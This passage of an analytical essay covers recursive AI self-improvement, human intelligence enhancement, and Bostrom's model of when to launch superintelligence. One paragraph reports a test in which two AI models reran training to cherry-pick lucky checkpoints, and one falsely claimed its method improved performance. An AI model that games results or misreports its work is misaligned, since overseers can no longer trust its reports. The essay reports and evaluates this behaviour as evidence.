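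Thorstad's objections count heavily against forecasts of unlimited intelligence, but much less against forecasts of machines that are several times better than people at most things. He concedes that diminishing returns may be no great obstacle to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A bottleneck that limited AI research to ten times its present speed would still allow a decade's progress in a year, which people might find abrupt.

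### A growth model

A simple equation shows what the two sides disagree about. Let *I* be the intelligence of the best AI systems, measured so that *I* = 1 at the start, and suppose that

d*I*/d*t* = *kI*ᵖ

where *t* is time in years. The constant *k* sets the initial pace, and the exponent *p* says how strongly greater intelligence speeds up further progress. If *p* = 0, intelligence doesn't help at all, and *I* grows in a straight line. If *p* = 1, doubling *I* doubles the speed of progress, which gives ordinary exponential growth. For other values of *p*, the solution is *I* = [1 + (1 − *p*)*kt*]^(1/(1 − *p*)).

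With *k* = 0.1 a year, three values of *p* give the following results.

| Years from the start | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.39 | no finite value |

After twenty years, intelligence has quadrupled if *p* is 0.5 and grown about 7.4-fold if *p* is 1. If *p* is 1.5, it grows without bound as the twentieth year approaches. A real system would eventually level off, but perhaps not before it reached 400. After five years, the three curves are still so close that a measurement with a 10 per cent error could hardly tell them apart.

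Bostrom's model in *Superintelligence* (2014) fits this equation. In it, AI's rate of improvement is the design effort going into it ("optimisation power") divided by the difficulty of improving it ("recalcitrance"). If effort grows in proportion to *I* and the difficulty stays the same, then *p* = 1. If the difficulty falls as 1/*I*, then *p* = 2 and there is an explosion. If it rises as the square root of *I*, then *p* = 0.5. To support the case of falling difficulty, Bostrom supposes that AI's capacity had been doubling every eighteen months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that effort was not constant, since the amount needed to sustain Moore's law rose eighteenfold. Assuming constant effort therefore seems a serious error in that part of Bostrom's case.

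Researchers could estimate *p* from doubling times. In this model, each doubling takes 2^(1 − *p*) times as long as the one before, which is about 71 per cent as long if *p* is 1.5 and about 41 per cent longer if *p* is 0.5. Several doublings in a row, each shorter than the last, would be good evidence that *p* is above 1, provided that nothing else was speeding them up.

That condition is hard to meet because AI companies keep buying chips and hiring people, which could accelerate progress even if AI contributed nothing. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, think the whole debate rests on less reliable data than most people realise, and that experiments are now the best way to get better data. One could, for example, give similar teams of researchers the same budget and computers, let each team use a different generation of AI, and compare how much better they made the next model.

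Researchers would also have to agree on what *I* measures. If they recorded the logarithm of *I*, exponential growth would become a straight line, and *p* would fall from 1 to 0 although nothing in the world had changed. The most sensible measure for judging whether an explosion would occur is probably how much useful research a system can do.

*p* may also change over time. *The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes AI's help with research as a series of overlapping S-shaped curves, one for each kind of work. In each, the help is slight at first, then grows quickly, then levels off. Progress would accelerate while AI was becoming good at many kinds of work at once, and slow down if no new kinds were left. A high *p* over one year is therefore weak evidence about the next ten years.

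### What AI contributes to AI research

Until recently, this was nearly all theory. In October 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reported a direct test of whether AI can invent something that improves AI. Epoch AI chose a training technique that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Two models that had no exposure to the paper describing it, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access. Their task was to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing one.

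Sol's gain, adjusted for how much its method slowed training, was 15 per cent of the human technique's, apparently achieved by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, although Fable 5 claimed in its write-up that it did. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that a lucky one would make their results look better. Fable 5 described this in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned it only in passing in its write-up. Two newer models did not match the paper's result either, although they had probably seen the paper in training.

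This is good evidence that these models could not run AI research on their own. However, the test covered only one technique, which Epoch AI picked because it had worked. Most human teams with the same budget would presumably also fail to invent a method as good as a successful published one, so the result would mean more with a human comparison group.

Other tests support the same conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents two questions from unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' researchers rejected both results. In November, five models fell short of the target on 25 machine-learning research challenges, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML*. In *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, another LessWrong post, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes the improvements that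 agents found in his experiment as real but not groundbreaking. They included adjusting a few constants and changing the random seed, the number that starts off a program's random choices.

But AI can speed up research without running it. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration is due to AI.

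The evidence has obvious gaps. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it might help competitors. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The conclusion is also about well-specified tasks, where AI was already strongest. Even so, it comes from outsiders who saw the internal data, and it is the best public evidence so far that AI is helping to improve AI on a large scale.

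Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on that assessment, thinks it implies a more dramatic speedup. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she points out that models improve both because researchers have new ideas and because companies train them on more computers. If faster ideas alone have doubled the overall pace, ideas must be arriving two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must have grown by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Finding ideas faster also makes new ones harder to find sooner, and after allowing for this, Cotra settles on about ten times. She compares this to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside.

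Cotra fears that faster researchers will build better AI, which will make them faster still. But her own figures also give sceptics some support, because a tenfold increase in research labour has only doubled progress. The need for computers to run experiments is already cancelling much of the benefit, as Thorstad would expect. One observed speed-up isn't enough to show whether the doubled progress will produce the next tenfold increase quickly enough, which is again the question about *p*.

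In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the assessment as showing no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. This would be important if true, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it.

Bottlenecks may be hard to see until other work speeds up. If researchers spend half their time on coding and half on work AI can't help with, even instant coding can at most double what they get done. Kwa, also at METR, applies similar reasoning to coding at Anthropic, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current systems automate each one, from 0 to 5. If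 bottlenecks matter, the lowest ratings will be a better guide to future progress than the average.

Later in November, METR published a wider update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR estimates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. In its original data, the length of the tasks that the best models could complete doubled about every four months, and Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. A steady doubling time would correspond to *p* = 1 if AI were the only thing driving progress. Since companies have also been adding chips and staff, the true value of *p* could be lower.

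The failed inventions are compatible with the faster progress at Anthropic, because a laboratory will move faster if people choose the ideas while AI writes the code, runs the experiments and finds the bugs. Anthropic has measured the return on AI combined with expert human judgement. The kind of intelligence explosion Good described needs machines to supply the judgement as well, or people will become the slowest part of the process. The claim that returns won't shrink too fast is therefore much more plausible than it was when Thorstad wrote, at least for the next few rounds of improvement. Nobody has comparable evidence for the many rounds that would take machines as far beyond people as people are beyond mice.

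### Soon or suddenly

"Soon" and "suddenly" are different predictions in the growth model. When *p* is above 1, the curve becomes infinite after 1/((*p* − 1)*k*) years. With *k* = 0.1, that is twenty years if *p* is 1.5 but a hundred if *p* is 1.1, so an explosion might be generations away. Rapid change also doesn't require an explosion. If *p* is exactly 1 and *k* is 2.3, intelligence grows about tenfold every year and a thousandfold in three, while its percentage growth rate stays constant.

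Chalmers avoided committing himself to either prediction by allowing centuries for the arrival of AI and decades for each later stage. Bostrom thought it highly likely that machines would go from roughly human ability to superintelligence within years at most, and possibly within minutes. Cotra says that naively extrapolating a compounding acceleration from METR's findings implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz reads the findings in much the same way and also calls the extrapolation naive. It assumes that *p* will stay high as the easier improvements run out, and there is very little evidence for or against that.

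Past forecasts give little reason to trust predicted dates. In 1996 Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, and he later disowned the argument behind it. Other forecasts have been too cautious. Chalmers did not expect human-level AI before the 2040s, and Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by 15 to 30 per cent, while METR's estimate for Anthropic was nearer 100. This record is a reason for wide error bars in both directions, and it doesn't support confidence that nothing dramatic can happen this decade.

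The date also depends on whether people keep developing AI. Chalmers thought a decision to stop was the most likely thing to prevent an intelligence explosion. Mowshowitz, who expects the outcome to be disastrous, points out that governments could still stop the companies, or the companies could stop themselves. When Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, they agreed that their government would probably not try to prevent advanced AI, because another country might then build it first. If they were right, each government may continue because it expects the others to, even if all of them would prefer to stop.

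## Whether enhanced humans could be the greater intelligence

A greater-than-human intelligence could be an enhanced human rather than a machine. If technology raised human intelligence far enough, it would achieve something transhumanists value and also bring about the singularity that forecasters describe. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) lists four ways such an intelligence might arise. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large networks and their users might "wake up" as a single mind. People might become so closely connected to computers that they would count as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

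Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based those dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. The biological route has little to do with hardware, so his forecast gives no date for it. He still thought intelligence amplification was very likely a much easier route than AI. He reasoned that the hardest problems in building a human mind had already been solved in nature, and that it should be easier to add to a working mind than to find out what a mind is and then build one.

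This was a reasonable guess in 1993, but engineers have since built machines that surpass people in parts of mathematics without first finding out what a mind is. Vinge was closer to the truth about people working with computers, which he also counted as amplification. He remarked that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test.

Erler and Müller (2025) explain in *AI as IA* why using tools to amplify intelligence may not count as enhancement. A calculator gives people the right answer by doing the multiplication for them, but it doesn't improve their mathematical ability. Most of the amplification since 1993 has been of this kind. Enhanced humans can be the greater intelligence only if something raises people's own ability.

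### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is the biological route whose gains are easiest to calculate. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors usually create several embryos, and a laboratory can read each one's DNA from a few cells. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait. Parents could use such scores to choose the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence.

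Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated how much this could achieve. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their paper, gives their main assumption: the embryos of one couple vary around an average with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 7.5 IQ points. If parents could see exactly which embryo was best, the average gain over picking one at random would be

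gain = 7.5 × *m*(*n*)

where *m*(*n*) is the average value of the highest of *n* random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The gain is therefore about 4.2 points for the best of two embryos, 11.5 for the best of ten and 18.8 for the best of a hundred. Going from ten embryos to a hundred adds only 7.3 points, because embryos far above the average are rare.

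Real scores are much less accurate. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 in the population, and the genetic variance among siblings is about half the variance among unrelated people. If a score explains a share *R*² of the variance in IQ, and is equally accurate when comparing siblings, the predicted IQs that parents choose among have a standard deviation of 15 × √(*R*²/2). The original calculation used 7.5, which corresponds to an *R*² of 0.5, so it in effect assumed that genes explain half the variance and that the score captures all of the genetic part. Because of the square root, a score that explained an eighth of the variance would give half the gain.

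| Variance in IQ that the score explains | Best of 2 | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (perfect prediction) | 4.2 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |
| 19% | 2.6 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 11.6 |
| 12% | 2.1 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 9.2 |
| 5% | 1.3 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

The 5 per cent row is close to the figure that *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* gives for scores published by 2022. The 12 per cent figure comes from *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’*, a 2025 study that used a combined score to predict general intelligence at age 25. The gain shown for 12 per cent is probably a little too high, because such scores partly reflect the effect of growing up in one family rather than another, which doesn't help in choosing between siblings.

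The 19 per cent figure comes from Nucleus Genomics, an American company that sells embryo comparisons. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, the company tested its September 2026 model on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry. It estimates that the highest-ranked of ten embryos would score 14.3 IQ points above the lowest and 7.2 points above an average embryo. The second figure is almost exactly what the formula gives.

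The Nucleus result is higher than some geneticists thought possible. *Science fictions* takes 14 per cent, a figure from a large sibling study, as the most that any score of this type could explain, which would mean a gain of about six points from ten embryos. It adds that a person's IQ score typically changes by eight points when they retake the test a month later. That noise could partly explain the disagreement, because a study will underestimate how much genes can predict if its test is short and unreliable. Outsiders will need to test the Nucleus model to settle the matter.

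Actual patients would gain much less than the table suggests. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online analysis using data from 2016 and 2017, puts the typical number of embryos at around five, and some of those don't survive freezing, fail to implant or miscarry. It estimates that selecting from ten embryos with the best score of the time would theoretically add about three points, but that two real groups of IVF patients would have gained only 0.39 and 0.68 points. If losses are similar today, a score as good as Nucleus claims would raise those gains to between about 1 and 1.6 points.

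All these numbers come from models, because nobody has followed selected children into adulthood. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that polygenic screening wasn't ready for clinical use. Porneso (2026) reports in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that the companies' promises have divided scientists.

A small average gain can still greatly increase the number of people with very high scores. If every child in a generation gained seven IQ points and the spread stayed the same, about four times as many would score above 145. A society with four times as many potential leading scientists might make discoveries noticeably faster. But very few of those scientists would be cleverer than the cleverest people alive today, which is what greater-than-human intelligence requires. Shulman and Bostrom similarly expected selection alone to have significant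 but probably not drastic effects over fifty years.

### Twenty-five years per generation

Iterated embryo selection, a much more powerful version, would repeat the selection in a laboratory. Technicians would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into sperm and eggs, combine these into new embryos and start again. Shulman and Bostrom suggested that each round might take six months or less. Ten rounds at seven points each would add 70 points in five years.

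That calculation is much too simple. Each round uses up some of the variation that the next depends on, and close inbreeding would bring out harmful recessive genes unless there were many donors. The scores come from people within the ordinary range, and nobody knows whether variants that add a point at an IQ of 100 still add one at 170. No test could measure an IQ of 200 either, because it should occur in only about one person in 76 billion.

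The laboratory steps are not available yet either. EA Forum's *iterated embryo selection* says the main technical obstacle is making human sperm and eggs from stem cells, and reports that the median forecaster on the prediction site Metaculus expects the first birth from such cells by 2033. Even if iterated selection worked, the children might be only distantly related to the parents who raised them, which would put many couples off.

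Even perfect embryo selection would not produce an intelligence explosion anywhere near as quickly as people usually imagine. An explosion needs each generation of minds to design the next, and a human designer takes about 25 years to grow up and train. If everyone took part, four generations of ordinary selection among ten embryos would add perhaps 28 IQ points in a century. Iterated selection would speed up the breeding, but the resulting children would still need as long to grow up. Better genetics could increase the gain from each round, but geneticists would still have to wait a couple of decades to see whether their last improvement had worked. AI companies, by contrast, release new models every few months and can run thousands of copies of each one on the day it is ready.

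### Drugs, implants and emulations

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait, but the drugs people now take for this purpose do very little. In a 2020 meta-analysis of 47 studies, Carl Roberts and colleagues compared three stimulants with placebos in healthy adults who were not sleep-deprived. Methylphenidate, which doctors prescribe for attention disorders, improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations overall and modafinil by 0.12, while dextroamphetamine had no detectable effect. On the IQ scale, 0.21 standard deviations would be about three points, though the trials measured tasks such as recall and sustained attention. The benefit also lasts only until the drug wears off.

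These drugs may be even less useful for difficult problems. In *Not So Smart?* (2023), Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 healthy volunteers each of the three drugs and a placebo in separate sessions. The volunteers had to choose the most valuable set of objects that would fit within a weight limit, a puzzle that quickly gets harder as objects are added. On the drugs they worked harder and tried more combinations, but the quality of their choices fell. The drop tended to be largest among those who had done best on the placebo. One small study can't settle the question, but this one provides no evidence that such drugs could push the most capable people beyond the human range.

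Brain-computer interfaces have achieved far more, mostly in restoring abilities that people have lost. In 2024, Nicholas Card and colleagues reported on a 45-year-old man with motor neurone disease whose speech had become very hard to understand. They implanted 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speaking, and a computer turned the signals into words from a vocabulary of 125,000. Over eight months it was right about 97.5 per cent of the time, at around 32 words a minute. This greatly improved his ability to talk to his family, but it was still much slower than healthy speech, which runs at roughly 150 words a minute.

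Erler and Müller point out that restoring a function can also add something new, because controlling a machine by thought is an ability no ordinary person has. That makes such an implant partly an enhancement by definition, but it doesn't make the user more intelligent. Robert Hampson and colleagues came closer to doing that in 2018, when they recorded activity in the memory regions of epilepsy patients who were remembering things correctly, then stimulated the same regions with matching patterns. Performance on the memory tasks rose by about 35 per cent. The patients already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, and many people with epilepsy have memory problems, so the result may not carry over to healthy people. Surgery also carries a risk of bleeding and infection, which is easier to justify for someone who cannot speak than for someone who wants a better memory.

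Brain emulation would go furthest, since software can run faster than neurons and can be copied. Whether or not the original person would survive as the emulation, one running a thousand times faster than a brain would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. Vinge calls this "weak superhumanity", and doubts that speed alone is enough. He asks whether a dog's mind, run very fast for the equivalent of a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. A human mind has better prospects, because people do solve hard problems if they have enough time. A fast emulation of a good mathematician might well prove theorems that no living mathematician could, by working on them for the equivalent of centuries.

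Researchers are a long way from being able to simulate a human brain. In 2024 Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and some 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simple simulation that correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding when the fly tastes sugar. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons. Also in 2024, another team mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of data, and at that rate a whole brain would need well over a billion terabytes. A map also leaves out much of what determines how neurons behave. Biologists finished the first wiring diagram of a worm with only 302 neurons in 1986, and decades later they still could not predict all its behaviour from the diagram.

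AI might speed up this research, as it has other research. But then machines would have become the greater intelligence first, and enhanced humans would be one of their products.

### Whether people must merge with AI

Kurzweil and Musk give a different reason for connecting brains to computers. As Erler and Müller describe Musk's argument, continuing progress in AI will make humans obsolete unless they radically augment themselves by merging with it. Musk co-founded the implant company Neuralink partly for this purpose. Kurzweil expects tiny devices to link the outer layers of the brain to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. The argument has three premises:

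1. AI without any human part will come to surpass unaided people in nearly everything.
2. People who cannot keep up with it will lose their influence over what happens.
3. People who merge with AI will be able to keep up.

Existing evidence supports much of the first premise. The second is plausible, although children and very old people keep some influence because far more capable people care about them. The third is the hardest to defend, because a merged person would have to keep up with machines that have no biological part to slow them down.

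Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) that people think and act at about 10 bits a second, roughly the rate of very fast typing. They concluded that an implant would not let Musk communicate with a computer much faster than he could by telephone, because the limit is in the brain and not in the fingers. Some neuroscientists think 10 bits is too low, but even a rate a hundred times higher would be tiny compared with the rate at which computers exchange data.

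Suppose a merged person's brain has to do 1 per cent of the work in each decision, at its usual speed, while the machine does the other 99 per cent a thousand times faster. The decision takes 0.01 + 0.99/1,000, or about 0.011, of the original time, so the merged person is about 91 times faster than an unaided one. The machine working alone would be a thousand times faster. Further improvements to the machine could never make the merged person more than 100 times faster than an unaided one.

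Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, makes a related point about consent. He assumes that any thinking that makes a decision the user's own has to happen in the user's brain. The brain can exchange information with the machine no faster than it can process it, which limits how much a person can authentically decide, however powerful the machine becomes. He proposes adding living brain tissue grown from stem cells, which he treats as having no upper limit in principle, though he thinks adding more would increase the risk to the person's identity. The limit on decisions follows fairly directly from his assumptions, but the proposal is much more speculative because nobody knows whether a large mass of added tissue would think at all.

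Defenders of merging could reply that the brain needn't take part in every step. A head of government makes a few important choices and leaves the details to thousands of officials, and a merged person could do the same with AI. Ten bits a second is plenty for choosing between two policies. But a person can give such instructions through a keyboard, so the implant adds very little. The arrangement also works only if the AI explains the options honestly and does what the person wanted, and merging was supposed to keep people safe when they couldn't rely on that.

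A close connection might make matters worse. Anyone who hijacked a brain-stimulating implant might be able to influence what its owner wanted, and an AI with bad aims would have the same opportunity. A milder problem is that people might stop being useful to the machines they work with, as happened in chess. In 1993 Vinge proposed letting teams of people and computers into chess tournaments. For some years such teams could beat computers playing alone, but programs eventually became so strong that human partners rarely improved their moves.

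Schneider's objection to uploading also applies to merging. She argues that anyone considering merging would need to know whether microchips can support consciousness and whether a person can survive having large parts of their brain replaced. If either answer is no, merging could be as fatal as uploading. A surgeon could leave the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness alone, assuming anyone could identify them, but those parts would still be slow and would bring back the bottleneck.

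Her objection is much stronger against replacing the brain than against adding a modest implant, which people might survive as easily as a pacemaker. So people could probably merge with AI a little and remain themselves, but that would not be enough to keep up with it. The case for implants is better when it rests on their benefits to the user, such as restoring speech or perhaps one day improving memory, since those benefits remain even if machines are more intelligent.

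### Making people cleverer first

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares also want to enhance people because of AI, but to make AI safe rather than to compete with it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that researchers will have to get the first superintelligence's goals right on the first attempt, and that today's researchers are nowhere near able to do so. They want an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, and suggest using the time to make people more intelligent so that somebody might eventually solve the problem. *Why 'great genes' matter for the American economy* reports a similar view in Silicon Valley, where interest in embryo screening comes partly from a fear that managing AI safely will require cleverer humans.

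The proposal depends on the halt because children take so long to grow up. A child conceived through embryo selection in 2027 would be ready to start serious research in the early 2050s. Cotra's naive extrapolation from METR's findings would put superintelligence 25 years earlier. Without a halt, selecting embryos now would almost certainly be too late to help. Enhancing adults would be quicker, but it might mean altering many genes in billions of brain cells, and some of those genes probably have most of their effect before birth.

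A halt would therefore have to last about thirty years. Vinge doubted that one could hold because somebody else would develop advanced AI first, and Chalmers's audience at West Point gave much the same reason. However, governments have limited some dangerous technologies for long periods, and advanced AI needs large data centres that are hard to hide. The proposal fails if a thirty-year halt is impossible. Even if one is possible, it is unclear what enhancement would add, because ordinary researchers could spend the same thirty years working on safety.

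Embryo selection with present methods would add very little to the supply of talented researchers. If parents used it for 100,000 children a year and each child gained seven IQ points, about 570 of them would score above 145, compared with 135 without selection. But about 130 million children are born each year, and if scores follow the usual distribution, roughly 175,000 of them would score above 145 anyway. Many of those children grow up in places where they will never have a good mathematics teacher. Finding and educating more of them would increase the supply far more than embryo selection could, and would start to produce results within a decade.

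Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly answer that they need people better than today's best, not more people of the same kind. But only much more powerful methods could produce such people. *New Paper* (2013), from MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), similarly judged that, apart from brain emulation, iterated embryo selection might be the only form of intelligence amplification strong enough to change the odds of a good outcome substantially. Iterated embryo selection has not yet produced a child.

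MIRI was also unsure whether such people would make the outcome better or worse. Cleverer people might be wiser and more likely to get the design right. But MIRI thought building AI was easier to divide among many researchers than making it safe, so more brilliant people would speed up the building more than the safety work. An effective halt would prevent this while it lasted, but enhanced researchers might be better at finding ways round it, such as working out how to train powerful AI on ordinary computers.

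Much also depends on what enhanced people would want. Someone with seven extra IQ points would be an ordinary clever person, with an upbringing and friends, and there would be no special reason to distrust them. Nobody could be confident about the motives of someone a hundred points beyond anyone who has ever lived, because selecting hard for one trait may change others. Such a person would at least have had a human childhood, which would make them easier to predict than a machine. But they would be much harder to supervise than someone with seven extra points, and only people like them could do the job that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

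## Whether ending ageing would justify the risk of building superintelligence

Bostrom's 2003 argument from 150,000 deaths a day favours speed only if other things are equal. They are not equal for superintelligence, which might end ageing but might also kill everyone. If it arrives sooner, fewer people will die of old age before it comes, but researchers will have less time to make it safe.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how much risk from superintelligence is worth accepting. He estimates that disease, ageing and other causes kill 170,000 people a day. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

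Bostrom prefers to compare building superintelligence to a heart operation rather than to Russian roulette, the comparison some writers have made. Without surgery, a patient with severe coronary disease might live for several more months, with a growing daily risk of a fatal attack. The operation might kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds, it will bring many healthier years. Whether to have it, and when, depends on the odds, how much better life would be afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon will soon be available.

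The comparison suits dying people much better than others, since the average person has about forty years left, not several months. An operation also endangers only the patient, who has agreed to it. And although every individual will die, humanity is not dying, because new people keep being born. Bostrom deliberately sets this last point aside by taking a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people now alive, and leaves the impersonal view for later work.

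### How much risk a longer life would repay

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy minus the median age. He supposes that if it were launched, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, the average person can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. Launching therefore increases life expectancy as long as *x* is below about 97 per cent.

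He also gives a general rule. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀)

where *m*₀ is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence, *m*₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. At a constant yearly risk *m*, a person lives another 1/*m* years on average, so the fraction compares the value of the life people have with the value of the life they might get. In the first example, *m*₀ is 1/40, *m*₁ is 1/1,400 and the two qualities are equal. If superintelligence raised the remaining years only from 40 to 60, perhaps because ageing itself resisted treatment, the highest worthwhile risk would be 33 per cent.

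This calculation values a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Many people care less about distant benefits, and economists represent this with a discount rate, which is added to both *m*₀ and *m*₁ in the formula. At 3 per cent a year, 40 years are worth about 18 undiscounted years and 1,400 are worth about 33. The highest worthwhile risk then falls from 97 to about 44 per cent.

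The same arithmetic gives these limits for three lengths of life. The middle row corresponds to an average lifespan of 150, since someone aged 33 would have 117 years left.

| Average years left after a successful launch | Same quality, no discounting | Same quality, 3% discount | Twice the quality, 3% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97% | 44% | 72% |
| 117 | 66% | 30% | 65% |
| 60 | 33% | 15% | 58% |

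The limits vary widely, but even the lowest is much higher than anyone would normally accept for a new technology. In the bottom row, making life twice as good raises the limit from 15 to 58 per cent. Someone who cites the higher figure is therefore relying mostly on the hope of general abundance rather than the prospect of ending ageing.

Yudkowsky and Soares could accept the rule and still refuse to launch superintelligence, because they think disaster is almost certain. They disagree with Bostrom partly about ethics, but a good deal of their disagreement is about how likely disaster is.

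### When to launch

Waiting gives researchers time to make superintelligence safer, but more people die in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic timing model, a launch today would have a probability *p*₀ of killing everyone, and safety research removes a fixed fraction *g* of the remaining risk each year. With *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), the expected years of life for someone now alive, if the launch comes after *t* years, are

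*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*)(1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

The first term is the life people can expect during the wait. The second multiplies the chance of surviving the wait by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that would follow. The best time to launch is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or immediately, if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. The formula gives the following waits.

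| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% | Launch once the risk has fallen to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no wait | no wait | 14 years | 69% |
| 5% | no wait | 8.8 years | 18 years | 32% |
| 10% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 14 years | 19% |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 9.4 years | 10% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |

Launching superintelligence early makes more sense when safety research progresses very slowly, because waiting achieves little, or very quickly, because researchers soon finish most of the work. The longest waits make sense when progress is moderate.

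In the model, the level of risk at which it is best to launch does not depend on the starting risk. Suppose the risk is now 32 per cent and safety research removes 5 per cent of the remaining risk each year. Another year's work would reduce the risk by about 1.6 percentage points. But about 2.5 per cent of people would die during that year, each losing a 68 per cent chance of a very long life, and this loss would roughly cancel the benefit of the extra safety. The best choice in the model is therefore to launch with an almost one-in-three chance of killing everyone.

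That result depends on an unrealistic death rate. Bostrom turns an average of 40 remaining years into a constant risk of 2.5 per cent a year. But his figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or about 0.75 per cent of the world's population, because most people are young and will die decades from now. A short delay would therefore lead to fewer than a third as many deaths as the model assumes. At today's death rate, with 5 per cent progress, waiting would be worthwhile until the risk fell to about 12 per cent, rather than 32 per cent. The figure would rise as the people now alive grew older, but the best wait would still be much longer than the table suggests.

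Discounting also lengthens most waits. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and 5 per cent progress, a 3 per cent discount rate raises the best wait from 8.8 to about 15 years. A better life after the launch usually shortens the wait, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, waiting would be worthwhile as long as the chance of reaching it was rising faster than people were dying or discounting the future.

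In a more elaborate model, Bostrom lets the speed of safety progress vary. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its predecessors. Once they have the system itself, he expects a "safety windfall": a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fairly rapid progress, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best course is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before using it at full scale.

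The value of this advice depends on how likely a developer is to pause. Bostrom says that whichever company is leading is only a few months ahead. That might cover the very rapid stage but not the year after it, unless competitors or governments agreed to wait too. A company that hurried to build the system and then felt unable to slow down would have given up years of earlier safety work for very little. The model also assumes that a catastrophe can happen only at launch, but a system capable enough to be worth studying might do serious harm while researchers were studying it.

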